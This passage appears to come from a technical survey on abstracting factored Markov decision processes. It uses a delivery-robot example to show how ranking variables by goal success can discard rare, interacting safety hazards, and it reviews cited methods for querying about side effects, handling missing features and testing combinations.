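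Unlike a ranking by average effect, the bound treats rare and common states alike. On a high battery, "go" delivers with probability 0.95 in an ordinary corridor and 0.475 in the dangerous combination. Any $\varepsilon$ below 0.475 therefore keeps these states apart, even though the combination occurs in only one run in 5,000. The total-effect index weights the same difference by how often it occurs, and gives the floor and the person 0.2% each.

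But the bound limits only the loss of expected return, not the worst outcome in a group. Take two states in which the action "go" leads to a delivery with probability 0.95. The remaining 5% of runs end in a breakdown from one state and in a collision from the other. If the reward counts only deliveries, the action values are equal and the states can share a group with $\varepsilon = 0$. Merging them loses no return, as the bound guarantees, but the probability of harm is zero in one state and 0.05 in the other. Adding a penalty for collisions helps only partly, because an action value is still an average over outcomes. With a penalty of 100, a collision risk of one in 10,000 lowers an action's value by 0.01, so an abstraction with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ may merge a state that carries this risk with a risk-free one.

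### From a ranking to a smaller model

Researchers had worked out a complete procedure for going from a ranking of variables to an abstract model well before these general bounds. Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, choose variables by their effect on the reward and then use the model's dependencies to complete the set:

1. For each variable in the reward function, fix its value and calculate how far the reward can still vary. Select the variables that leave the least variation.
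2. Add all the ancestors of the selected variables, using the backward algorithm.
3. Group the states that agree on all the selected variables, and delete the other variables from the descriptions of the actions.
4. Give each group a reward halfway between the lowest and highest rewards of its states.
5. Solve the small model, and use each group's action in all of its states.

Their example is a robot that fetches coffee from a shop across the street. Six yes/no variables record whether the robot is in the office, has coffee, has an umbrella and is wet, whether the user has coffee, and whether it is raining. At each step the reward is 0.8 if the user has coffee, plus 0.2 if the robot is dry. The reward can vary by only 0.2 among states that agree on whether the user has coffee, but by 0.8 among states that agree on whether the robot is wet. Step 1 therefore selects the variable for whether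 the user has coffee, and step 2 adds the robot's location and whether it has coffee. Dropping the other three variables shrinks the model from 64 states to eight.

Because step 2 keeps all the ancestors, the small model's transition probabilities are exact, as in AlwaysSafe's safety model. Only the rewards are approximate. Let $\delta$ be the largest range of rewards within any group. The midpoint in step 4 is then wrong by at most $\delta/2$. Dearden and Boutilier prefer it to an average because it gives the tightest guarantee, although an average might do better in typical cases. They prove that

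$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first reward is the same under any policy, and the policy loses at most $\delta$ on each later step. For the coffee robot, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, so the total discounted loss is at most 3.8.

Planning in the small model took 2% of the time, and the policy chose an optimal action in 63 of the 64 states. In the remaining state, it is raining and the robot is dry and in the office, without coffee or an umbrella. The optimal policy picks up the umbrella first, but the abstract policy sends the robot out without it. The paper's table of optimal values implies a loss of about 3.1 out of 15.7, which is close to the bound. The loss is this large because the robot never dries off, so it loses 0.2 at every later step.

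Dearden and Boutilier then tested the procedure on a larger version with 2,048 states, which took 1,588 seconds to solve in full. Its optimal values range from 22.4 to 42.0.

| States in small model | Time | States with a wrong action | Average loss | Largest loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.34 s | 42.9% | 8.26 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
| 64 | 1.03 s | 20.8% | 3.27 | 7.39 | 7.6 |
| 256 | 9.74 s | 6.6% | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

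The largest loss was close to the bound every time, even when the average was small. With 256 states, the worst-affected state lost almost nine times the average, so a modeller who looked only at the average would underestimate that state's loss.

The results were poorer on a manufacturing problem in which a machine shapes, cleans, paints and joins two objects. The procedure could produce only one useful abstraction, which reduced 512 states to 32. The average loss was 5.99 on a scale from 0 to 20. A modeller who wanted a smaller loss had no finer abstraction to try, because adding any variable would also have added too many of its ancestors. The coffee robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. Selecting "wet" in step 1 would add rain and the umbrella in step 2, returning the model to 64 states.

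A poor abstraction can still save time. Policy iteration, the algorithm used here, repeatedly improves a starting policy. Starting from the 64-state solution cut the time to solve the full coffee problem from 1,588 to 588 seconds. Starting from the more accurate 256-state solution took 1,106 seconds, and Dearden and Boutilier had no way to predict that it would be slower.

Step 1 does not depend on how often anything happens. If staying dry earned 2 per step instead of 0.2, "wet" would rank first and cause rain and the umbrella to be included, no matter how rarely it rained. The procedure can therefore keep a rare hazard if the reward function penalizes it enough.

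The bound is also absolute, which matters when the main task is impossible. If the robot could never get coffee, staying dry would be all it could achieve, and under the abstract policy it might still get wet.

### Ignoring weak influences

Step 2 keeps every ancestor, including those with hardly any effect. In a variant of the coffee problem, the robot hands over the coffee successfully with probability 0.8 or 0.7, depending on whether the robot is wet. That small difference makes "wet" an ancestor of the user's coffee, and the small model grows to full size.

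Dearden and Boutilier therefore also describe inexact abstraction, which ignores such influences and uses a probability of 0.75 in both cases. The small model is then not strictly an MDP, because earlier events can reveal something about the missing variable. For example, a robot that has just crossed the street is more likely to be wet than one that has stayed in the office. The planner ignores this information so that it can keep using standard algorithms.

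It is also harder to decide which influences are weak enough to ignore. An error of 0.05 in a probability matters little if both outcomes are about equally good, but Dearden and Boutilier warn that "even small errors in prediction can be disastrous if they have important consequences". Measuring those consequences requires the values of the states, which the planner can calculate only by solving the problem.

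A cruder rule avoids this circularity by assuming that an error always affects the best and worst possible values. Let $\eta$ be the largest total error in the probabilities of an action's effects, and let $M^+$ and $M^-$ be upper and lower limits on the value of any state. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\big(\delta + \eta\,(M^+ - M^-)\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the coffee problem, the probabilities of success and failure are each wrong by 0.05, so $\eta = 0.1$. Rewards between zero and one put every value between 0 and 20. The formula gives a maximum loss of 41.8, more than twice what any policy can earn. The rule is safe because it permits very few deletions, but for the same reason it seldom helps. Dearden and Boutilier suggest adjusting the abstraction while solving the problem, and offer no algorithm for judging the importance of weak influences more accurately.

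### Scoring a subset in the full problem

Another approach is to try out a set of variables and see how well the resulting policy performs. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez (2019), in *Learning Compact Models for Planning with Exogenous Processes*, do this for variables that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather, traffic or the movements of other robots. The delivery robot's floor and person are variables of this kind. For each candidate set $C$, the program plans with only those variables and runs the resulting policy $\pi_C$ in a simulator of the full problem. The score is

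$$J(C) = V^{\pi_C} - \lambda\,|C|,$$

where $V^{\pi_C}$ is the expected return in the full problem, $|C|$ is the number of variables in the set, and $\lambda$ is a charge for each one.

Unlike Dearden and Boutilier's bound, this score reflects how the policy performs in the simulator. This matters because, as Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez point out, an agent whose model leaves out something harmful will expect more reward than it gets. The simulator includes the omitted variables, so the harm lowers the score if it occurs during the simulated runs and the reward function penalises it.

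To avoid trying every set, the method starts with the variables that affect the reward directly, which it finds by changing one variable at a time in randomly chosen situations. It then repeatedly adds the variable that gives the most information about how the selected part of the state will change, until the score stops rising. On a small grid with five external variables, the results matched those of an exhaustive search when $\lambda$ was high but were worse at lower values, where the best sets were larger.

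In a simulated factory with 22 external variables, the method earned an average return of 226, compared with 186 for the directly relevant variables alone. A simpler method, which starts with an empty set and adds randomly chosen variables one at a time, earned nothing. Several variables affected the reward, but no single one improved the policy, so the simpler method never got past the empty set. In a crowded room with 124 external variables, the full method earned 545 and the directly relevant variables 260. The simpler method earned 188, even though the researchers had hand-picked a better starting set for it.

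The full method would still miss the delivery robot's hazards. The reward depends directly only on whether the robot delivers, so the initial set is empty. The search tries the battery level first because it is the most informative variable about the outcome. But knowing the battery level never changes the best action, so the score does not rise and the search stops before it reaches the floor or the person. Random error in the simulations could keep the search going, but it would also hide the benefit of observing the two hazards. Chitnis and Lozano-Pérez estimated each score from 500 runs, which gives a standard error of about 0.015 at a delivery probability of 0.88. That is almost 200 times the 0.000078 that the robot gains by observing both hazards. They acknowledge that adding variables in groups would sometimes work better.

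### Why the best subset is hard to find

Checking every group of variables soon becomes impractical, because there are about 848 million ways to choose ten variables out of forty, and each choice needs a new model and a new policy. Dearden and Boutilier considered adding the best-ranked variables one by one, but noted that the best single variable may not belong to the best pair.

For example, suppose a robot earns 10 if a parcel's colour matches its shelf's colour and another 2 if the parcel is dry. Knowing whether the parcel is dry leaves a reward range of 10, while knowing only one of the colours leaves a range of 12, so dryness ranks first. But the best pair of variables is the two colours, which leave a range of only 2, while dryness and one colour leave a range of 10. Ranking variables separately gives the best set when the reward is a sum of independent contributions, one from each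 variable.

Bhargav, Ghasemi and Sundaram (2024), in *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Selection for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, prove that a closely related problem is hard even to approximate. An agent sees the state only through a limited number of sensors, each of which reveals part of it, and must choose the sensors that allow the policy with the highest return. This is like choosing the set $C$ with the highest $V(C)$, the best result achievable by a policy that sees only the variables in $C$. However, the agent keeps the full model and uses it to estimate what it cannot see, whereas dropping a variable also removes it from the model.

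The proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks whether $k$ sets from a given collection can together contain all of $n$ elements. No known algorithm always answers this quickly. Bhargav and colleagues turn each set into a small process in which the agent earns a reward only if a sensor shows it the starting state. They add about $n^c$ more processes, with $c > 1$, that give rewards only if the chosen sets cover every element. With ten elements, three sensors, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 4$, a choice that covers nine elements earns at most about 0.1% of the return from a full cover. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best return would therefore reveal whether a full cover exists.

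Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best return unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the algorithm can look up the best policy for any set of sensors without spending time computing it, so choosing the sensors is hard even without the planning. The paper gives the unreachable factor as $n^{1-c}$ and describes $n$ as the number of state variables, but in the proof $n$ is the number of elements, and the model has more than $n^c$ variables. The factor is therefore less extreme when measured by the number of variables, but the conclusion about fixed fractions still holds.

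Bhargav and colleagues also show how a greedy method, which always adds the sensor with the largest immediate benefit, can fail. With illustrative numbers, sensor 1 is worth 11 per step and sensor 2 is worth 10. Sensor 3 is worth nothing alone but adds 1,000 when combined with sensor 2. If the agent can have two sensors, the greedy method picks 1 and 2, and the agent earns 21 per step, while it would earn 1,010 with sensors 2 and 3. As the joint reward grows, the greedy total becomes an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total.

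The method did much better in the paper's experiments. On 20 random problems with four yes/no variables and a limit of two sensors, it achieved 90% of the best return on average. This is weak evidence about hazards, because there were only six pairs of variables to choose from and no reward was negative, so even a bad choice could achieve a fair return. Randomly generated rewards are also unlikely to include a large bonus or penalty that depends on one particular combination.

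A search can also start with all the variables and remove the least useful one each time. For the delivery robot, this can reveal that the floor and the person matter together. Adding either one alone to an empty set gains nothing, so a search that adds variables can't rank either above the parcel's colour. A search that removes variables would discard the colour and the battery first, since the robot loses nothing without them. It would keep both hazards if it could calculate the losses exactly and had no cut-off above 0.000078. But it has to start by solving the full model, which is the work the smaller model was meant to avoid.

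## Features that matter for safety but not for the goal

A modeller could defend ranking variables by goal success with a four-step argument:

1. Harm ends a run before the robot reaches the goal.
2. Harm therefore lowers the goal probability.
3. A variable that makes harm more likely therefore lowers the goal probability too.
4. The variables that cause harm will therefore come near the top of the ranking.

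For the original delivery robot, the first three steps are correct. A collision ends the run, and a wet floor lowers the delivery probability by 0.0088. The fourth step fails because only 100 of the roughly 120,000 unsuccessful runs in a million involve collisions. The other failures are harmless, but a low battery makes them eight times as likely, so the battery ranks first.

The third step can also fail. Suppose a newly polished floor caused one more collision per hundred runs but prevented one breakdown per hundred by letting the wheels turn more freely. The delivery probability would stay the same, so the polish would rank at the bottom even though it made the robot more dangerous.

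### When harm does not stop the robot

The first step is true by definition if success means reaching the goal before any unsafe state, as in the work of Omidi and colleagues. But a modeller must decide which states are unsafe before using that definition. Until then, any delivery counts as a success, regardless of what happened on the way.

In a variant of the example, the delivery robot is heavy enough to knock someone over and carry on. If the floor is wet and a person is present, "go" still causes a collision with probability 0.5, but the robot then delivers with the usual probability for its battery level. A robot that always goes now delivers with probability exactly 0.88 and still has about 100 collisions per million runs.

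A collision no longer affects delivery, so the floor and the person are not ancestors of the goal and have exactly zero effect on it. The table gives each variable's difference of conditional means under the policy that always goes.

| Variable | Ancestor of delivery | Effect on delivery | Ancestor of collision | Effect on collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low battery | yes | −0.35 | no | 0 |
| wet floor | no | 0 | yes | +0.01 |
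| person | no | 0 | yes | +0.005 |
| parcel colour | no | 0 | no | 0 |

Lowering the cut-off or collecting more data would not bring the floor and the person into the model, because neither variable affects delivery. More frequent collisions would not change this either. If the floor were wet in half of all runs and a person were present in half, the robot would hit someone in one run in eight, but both variables would still rank level with the colour of the parcel.

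If a modeller drops these features, the smaller model leads to the same policy as the full one, with the same delivery probability, so it passes every test that counts only deliveries.

### When failure and harm coincide

The argument for goal-based ranking is sound in some problems. Suppose an aircraft has to cross an airspace, and every flight either crosses safely or ends in a collision. If $f(x)$ is the probability of reaching the goal from starting values $x$, and $h(x)$ is the probability of harm, then $h(x) = 1 - f(x)$. Each variable therefore accounts for the same share of the variance in both, so ranking by success gives the same order as ranking by harm, and the modeller needs only one analysis.

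Most tasks can also fail harmlessly. With $n(x)$ for the probability of a harmless failure, and with every collision still ending the run,

$$f(x) = 1 - h(x) - n(x).$$

The ranking by success is still a good guide to harm if $n(x)$ hardly varies. But for the original delivery robot, $n(x)$ varies far more than $h(x)$. For the heavier variant, the formula does not hold, because the same run can deliver the parcel and injure someone.

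The objective should arguably include everything that matters. Dearden and Boutilier's procedure, for example, keeps a hazard if the reward function penalises it enough. But somebody has to identify the harms before the ranking can find their causes.

### Keeping the variables is not enough

A cautious modeller might keep the floor and the person in the model despite their low rank. In the variant, doing so does not by itself change the planner's choices. The probability of delivery is 0.05 higher for going than for waiting in every state, including the dangerous ones, so a planner that counts only deliveries always goes.

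Suppose each delivery adds 1 to the objective and each collision subtracts a penalty $\lambda$. In the dangerous combination, going gains 0.05 in deliveries and loses $0.5\lambda$ in penalties, so waiting is better whenever $\lambda > 0.1$. Without the floor and person features, the planner can use only the average collision probability of 0.0001. It would then wait only if $\lambda > 500$, and it would have to wait in every run.

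| Floor and person in the model | Penalty | Best policy | Deliveries per million | Collisions per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | always go | 880,000 | 100 |
| yes | none | always go | 880,000 | 100 |
| no | 1 | always go | 880,000 | 100 |
| yes | 1 | wait if wet and occupied, otherwise go | 879,990 | 0 |

Limiting the probability of harm, as AlwaysSafe does through a separate cost function, leads to a similar result. If the robot may cause at most ten collisions per million runs and cannot observe the hazards, it can go in only 10% of runs and makes 835,000 deliveries. A robot that observes the hazards can make 879,991 deliveries within the same limit.

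In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey research on learned models that predict the consequences of actions. They distinguish information sufficient for a task from information sufficient for safety, and warn that showing a feature is irrelevant to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety cost. For example, the game-playing program MuZero learns to predict only rewards, values and good actions, so nothing in its training preserves information about a hazard that affects none of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also note that a planner with accurate predictions can still fail if its reward, costs and constraints all omit the hazard.

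### When nobody has said which features matter

The penalty and the limit both require someone to have named collisions as a harm. Users often give a robot a goal but forget to mention what it should leave alone. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method for this situation in factored MDPs. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty. Other routes require moving a box, which may contain something fragile, or opening a door.

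The method sorts features into three groups. The robot may change free features, such as its own location, and must not change locked ones. The remaining features are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. A safely-optimal policy is the best policy that never enters a state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. The researchers find it with a linear program. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The program maximises

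$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s,a) = 0 \text{ for every forbidden state } s,$$

with further constraints that make $x$ consistent with the transition probabilities.

This policy may be slow, or may not exist, so the robot can ask the user which unknown features it may change. To avoid pointless questions, it first finds the features that some optimal policy would change:

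1. Treat every unknown feature as free and find the best policy. It crosses the carpet, so the carpet goes on the list.
2. Lock the carpet and solve again. The best policy now moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both go on the list.
3. Lock other combinations of listed features. Locking the carpet and box 1 leads to a route that moves box 2. Locking that box as well leads to a route that only opens door 2.
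4. Stop once no combination of locked features adds anything new.

The procedure never lists box 3 or door 3, because no optimal policy would change them, whatever the user answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure finds every feature worth asking about. In the worst case, it must solve one planning problem for every subset of the listed features. It can skip a subset if an earlier solution leaves those features unchanged, which removes 11 of the 16 subsets in this example.

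#### Choosing the question

The user may have time for only one question about $k$ features. The robot should choose a question that will not look much worse than another once the answers are known. Let $Q$ be the set of features it asks about and $W$ the set that the user would allow it to change. The value after the answer, $u(Q, W)$, is that of the best policy that changes no unknown feature outside $Q \cap W$. The maximum regret of a question is

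$$\mathrm{MR}(Q) = \max_{Q',\,W}\big[u(Q',W) - u(Q,W)\big],$$

where $Q'$ is any other question about $k$ features. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

In this example with invented times, the carpet route takes 8 minutes, the route with box 1 and door 2 takes 11, the route with box 2 and door 2 takes 12, and the route with only door 2 takes 15. A long detour that changes no unknown features takes 20. The table shows the worst case for three questions about two features.

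| Question about | User would allow changes to | Time after this question | Time after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet and door 2 | box 1 and door 2 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| carpet and box 1 | box 1 and door 2 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| box 1 and door 2 | carpet only | 20 | 8 | 12 |

The robot asks about the carpet and door 2. Permission for either one can help on its own, but permission to move box 1 is useless without permission to open the door.

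Zhang and colleagues tested the method over 1,500 trials in a 6 × 6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets of unknown status. Their algorithm always matched an exhaustive search, which soon became too slow as $k$ grew. They also tried a greedy heuristic that builds the question from one promising route at a time. It often did as well when $k$ was small but fell behind as $k$ increased, and the gap was largest for questions about four out of ten relevant carpets. Once $k$ approached the number of unknown features, every method found good questions. In *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a shorter account of the work, they acknowledge that the heuristic is faster.

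These experiments measure how long each method takes to find a question and how close that question's maximum regret is to the smallest possible value. They don't test whether people answer the questions correctly, which the robot's safety depends on.

#### Asking before deleting

The method would work for the heavy delivery robot if its model included a yes/no variable for whether it has collided with a person. The policy that makes the most deliveries never waits, so it sometimes changes that variable. The robot would therefore ask whether it may collide with people. Until it had permission, it would wait whenever the floor was wet and a person was present. A modeller could then run the ancestor algorithm from the collision variable to find the variables for the wet floor and the person.

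Pursuing the goal helps to reveal the hazard, because the method looks for features that the best policy would change rather than features that affect the goal. But Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot knows the complete MDP. If a modeller had already deleted the collision variable as irrelevant to delivery, the robot could not ask about it. The robot therefore has to ask its questions before the modeller simplifies the MDP.

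The ban on changing unknown features is also absolute. If waiting carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of a collision, no policy would satisfy the ban. A feature that changes by itself, such as the position of a wandering cat, would cause the same problem. Permissions can also depend on one another, as when a user allows interior doors to be open only while the exterior doors are shut. Zhang and colleagues discuss such cases, but handling them all could require a separate policy for every combination of feature values.

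Later work lets the user respond in other ways. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that chooses which form of feedback to request in each region of the state space, and reports fewer harmful side effects in four simulated tasks. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) presents ASQ, a method that identifies features that earlier demonstrations hardly covered and requests new demonstrations about them. Methods that learn rewards from demonstrations typically start from a fixed list of features, so someone still has to choose the right features for the list.

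### What an incomplete objective can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how bad the outcome can be when an objective omits something people care about. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A resource limit, $C(s) \le 0$, prevents all attributes from rising together. The robot's objective depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that objective's value.

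If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a utility of 18.8, and the system maximises only revenue and engagement. If it raises these two together and lowers the others together, utility peaks at 20 when all four are at 5. The system continues until revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the others are at zero, which reduces utility to 14.1.

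The loss stops there because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility is bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, a robot with any incomplete objective ends up at or below any given level of utility, however low. The NeurIPS meta-review of the paper (2020) was favourable overall but questioned how far the results apply to current systems.

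The delivery robot does not meet these assumptions. It has two actions, and wet floors and people appear with a fixed frequency, so it cannot cause unlimited harm. But it makes the same kind of trade. In the dangerous combination, going instead of waiting raises the delivery probability by 0.05 and the collision probability by 0.5, so going scores higher under an objective that counts only deliveries. If waiting delivered just as often, both actions would score the same, and a planner might choose either.

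Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also rank attributes by a quantity they call sensitivity, which differs from the sensitivity of the goal probability. It is the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on an attribute:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}.$$

In the recommendation example, the sensitivity to each attribute is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, it is 0.17 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the objective contains the right two attributes. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point, the omitted attributes have the higher sensitivity, so the objective that was a good choice at first has become a bad one because of how the system changed the world.

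The researchers therefore suggest updating the objective regularly. They prove that including the most sensitive attributes improves utility near the current state, as long as the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for people to respond. They also suggest holding every omitted attribute constant, much as Zhang and colleagues lock unknown features, but acknowledge that this is hard when there are many omitted attributes and nobody has listed them.

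Updating an objective may also require a feature the robot has never used. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes Feature Expansive Reward Learning, an earlier method for learning such a feature. To teach a robot arm to keep away from a laptop, a person guides it several times from above the laptop to somewhere safe. A neural network then learns a new feature whose value falls along each of these paths.

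### Features missing from the state

A feature can also be missing from the state. The agent then cannot tell when harm is likely, even if the objective penalises harm heavily. The third row of the penalty table shows this for the delivery robot. Adding a penalty corrects an objective that omits harm, but an agent whose state lacks a feature needs a new observation or help from someone who can see more.

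*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), an early study of this problem, gives the example of a car that learns to drive in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car cannot tell whether an ambulance is present, so it keeps driving when it should pull over, and more training in the same simulator cannot fix this.

A simulator state is called a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look like it. An expert who can see the real state labels the action acceptable or unacceptable. One "unacceptable" label proves that the simulator state is a blind spot, but it may still be one if every label so far is "acceptable". For example, if the action is unacceptable in 1% of the matching real states, there is a 37% chance that the labels for 100 randomly chosen ones will all be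 "acceptable".

Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined these labels statistically and trained a classifier to predict blind spots, so that the agent can ask for help there. They tested it on two simple computer games with simulated experts. In a version of FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird between pipes but cannot see whether a pipe is copper or steel. It loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes. The table shows results with an expert who objects only to serious mistakes.

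| How the agent learned its blind spots | Reward | Share of steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|
| no learning, always asks | 12.66 | 100% |
| the expert corrects the agent as it plays | −125.44 | 14% |
| the expert demonstrates, and every difference counts as an error | −186.46 | 23% |
| no learning, never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| the expert demonstrates, then reviews the differences | −373.46 | 5% |

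Corrections reduced the damage, but the agent still earned far less reward than when it always asked. Demonstrations followed by a review were worse than no help. The expert flew low near copper pipes from the start, so the data contained no examples from the dangerous height. The review then cleared the early states, and the agent flew high without asking.

The classifier can work only if blind spots are associated with something the agent observes, such as the size or colour of an ambulance. The delivery robot fails this condition because its battery and parcel colour are independent of the floor and the person. If it observed only those two features, it would have to ask for help in every run or not at all. When a modeller has removed the features deliberately, the modeller can use the full model to identify the affected states, and restoring the features is better than having the agent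 ask for help.

#### Recent work on missing features

Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, calls a missing feature "relatively ignorable" if, roughly, the best action is the same whatever its value. In a test on a 2 × 2 grid, a standard learning algorithm earned 9.79 on average when a hidden feature had no effect, and 7.06 when the feature could reverse the agent's movements.

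That experiment is tiny, but the condition is useful for the heavy delivery robot. If only deliveries count, the floor and the person are ignorable because going is always the best action. With a penalty above 0.1 per collision, the best action depends on them, so they are no longer ignorable. A modeller who calls a feature ignorable therefore has to say for which objective.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for signs of a missing feature in records of how people or other agents behaved. If they acted differently in two situations that look identical in the records, something unrecorded may explain the difference. The method represents everything unrecorded about a run as a single hidden factor and estimates how much information that factor might contain. When the amount is small, an analyst can use the records with more confidence.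 For the delivery robot, however, operators who waited only on wet, occupied floors would appear inconsistent in only one run in 5,000.

An agent can also try to infer the missing feature while it acts. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes a ground vehicle that learns a representation of hidden conditions as it drives. In simulation and on real rough terrain, the representation improved performance and made the policies safer. This approach suits conditions that affect the vehicle's motion before they become dangerous. A delivery robot might detect a wet floor when its wheels slip, but if it cannot sense people, it might not detect a person until it hits them.

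## Rare interactions between variables

The delivery robot's two hazards, a wet floor and a person, are dangerous only together. Let $h(w, p)$ be the collision probability when the robot goes, with $w = 1$ for a wet floor and $p = 1$ for a person. The size of the interaction is

$$h(1,1) - h(1,0) - h(0,1) + h(0,0) = 0.5 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 0.5.$$

It would be zero if the two effects simply added up.

An analyst can overlook this danger for two reasons. It comes from a combination of variables, so studying one variable at a time does not reveal it, and the combination is rare, so ordinary runs seldom include it. Two variants of the robot example separate these reasons. In the first, the only hazard is spilt oil, which is present in 0.02% of runs and causes a collision in half of those. In the second, the floor is wet in half of all runs and a person is present in half.

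| Hazard | Probability of the dangerous state | Collision probability after one change from the nominal state | Variance explained by single variables | Random runs for a 95% chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spilt oil | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 100% | 29,956 |
| common wet floors and people | 0.25 | 0 | 67% | 23 |
| rare wet floors and people (original robot) | 0.0002 | 0 | 3% | 29,956 |

Random testing is likely to miss the oil, but changing one variable at a time finds it immediately. When wet floors and people are both common, random testing is likely to find the hazard, but changing one variable at a time misses it. Both methods miss the original robot's hazard.

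The figure of 29,956 is the smallest $n$ for which $(1 - 0.0001)^n \le 0.05$. An analyst who saw no collisions in that many runs could conclude with 95% confidence only that the collision probability is at most about 0.0001, its true value.

### Ranking by collisions instead of deliveries

A robot that always goes is 100 times as likely to collide when the floor is wet as it is on average, and 50 times as likely when a person is present. The battery level makes no difference. The variance-based indices are therefore very different when the output is collision instead of delivery.

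| Variable | Delivery, first-order | Delivery, total-effect | Collision, first-order | Collision, total-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| battery | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0 | 0 |
| floor | 0.004% | 0.20% | 2.0% | 99.0% |
| person | 0.002% | 0.20% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| parcel colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The battery falls from first place to last, tied with the colour of the parcel. But even after changing the output, an analyst who uses the first-order index with a 5% cut-off would drop all four variables, because about 97% of the variance in collision probability comes from the interaction.

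This happens whenever two rare, independent conditions are dangerous only together. Let their probabilities be $p$ and $q$, and let $c$ be the collision probability when both hold. The total variance is $c^2pq(1-pq)$, and the part due to the interaction is $c^2p(1-p)q(1-q)$. The interaction's share is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

The interaction's share of the variance is one third when each condition holds half the time, 97% for the original robot, and close to 100% when both are extremely rare. The first-order index therefore becomes less useful as the dangerous combination becomes rarer.

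### What each remedy detects and costs

The total-effect index detects joint effects, and an analyst with the complete model can calculate it exactly by going through all 16 starts. In a larger model, the analyst would have to estimate it by sampling pairs of starts that differ only in a fresh draw of one variable:

$$T_i = \frac{E\big[(h(X) - h(X^{(i)}))^2\big]}{2\operatorname{Var}(h(X))},$$

where $X^{(i)}$ is the start $X$ with variable $i$ drawn again. A pair says something about the floor only if a person is present and exactly one of the two floors is wet. That happens in about one pair in 2,500, so the joint state's rarity is still a problem.

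Reliability engineers, such as those who assess nuclear power stations, use ratios instead. The risk achievement worth of a component is the risk when the component has definitely failed, divided by the ordinary risk. Treating each hazard as a failed component gives 100 for the wet floor, 50 for the person and 1 for a low battery. A related measure, Fussell–Vesely importance, is the share of the risk that would disappear if the component never failed. It is 100% for both the floor and the person, because removing either hazard prevents every collision.

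These ratios need only one or two extra calculations per variable, and dividing by the ordinary risk stops a rare harm from looking unimportant. They fail when a variable's effect reverses depending on another variable. For example, a robot might have hard or soft tyres and drive on carpet or tiles, with all four combinations equally likely. If collisions occur with probability 0.001 when the tyres don't suit the floor and never otherwise, the average risk is 0.0005. It stays at 0.0005 when the analyst fixes either variable alone, so every risk achievement worth is 1. However, the total-effect index is 100% for both variables.

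An analyst can also start from the failures and ask what they have in common. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{wet} \mid \text{collision})}{P(\text{wet})} = \frac{P(\text{collision} \mid \text{wet})}{P(\text{collision})} = 100,$$

so this comparison produces the same number as the risk achievement worth, but from accident records instead of a model. Very few accidents are needed. If the floor were irrelevant, the chance that two collisions would both happen on wet floors would be one in 10,000. A single collision is less informative when there are many variables to check. With 200 irrelevant variables that each take a rare value in 1% of runs, about two will have their rare values in any given collision by coincidence. A second collision would clear most of these, but the robot has two collisions only once in 20,000 runs on average, and each may injure someone.

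#### Testing combinations on purpose

Software testers often choose a small set of tests that covers every pair of values. For the delivery robot, five tests are enough:

| Test | Battery | Floor | Corridor | Parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | dry | empty | blue |
| 2 | high | wet | person | red |
| 3 | low | dry | person | red |
| 4 | low | wet | empty | red |
| 5 | low | wet | person | blue |

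Tests 2 and 5 include the dangerous combination. If the analyst runs all five tests three times, the robot faces the combination six times, and the chance of at least one collision is $1 - 0.5^6 \approx 98\%$. That takes 15 runs, compared with almost 30,000 random ones. The number of tests needed also grows slowly with the number of variables. Eight tests can cover every pair of values of twenty yes/no variables.

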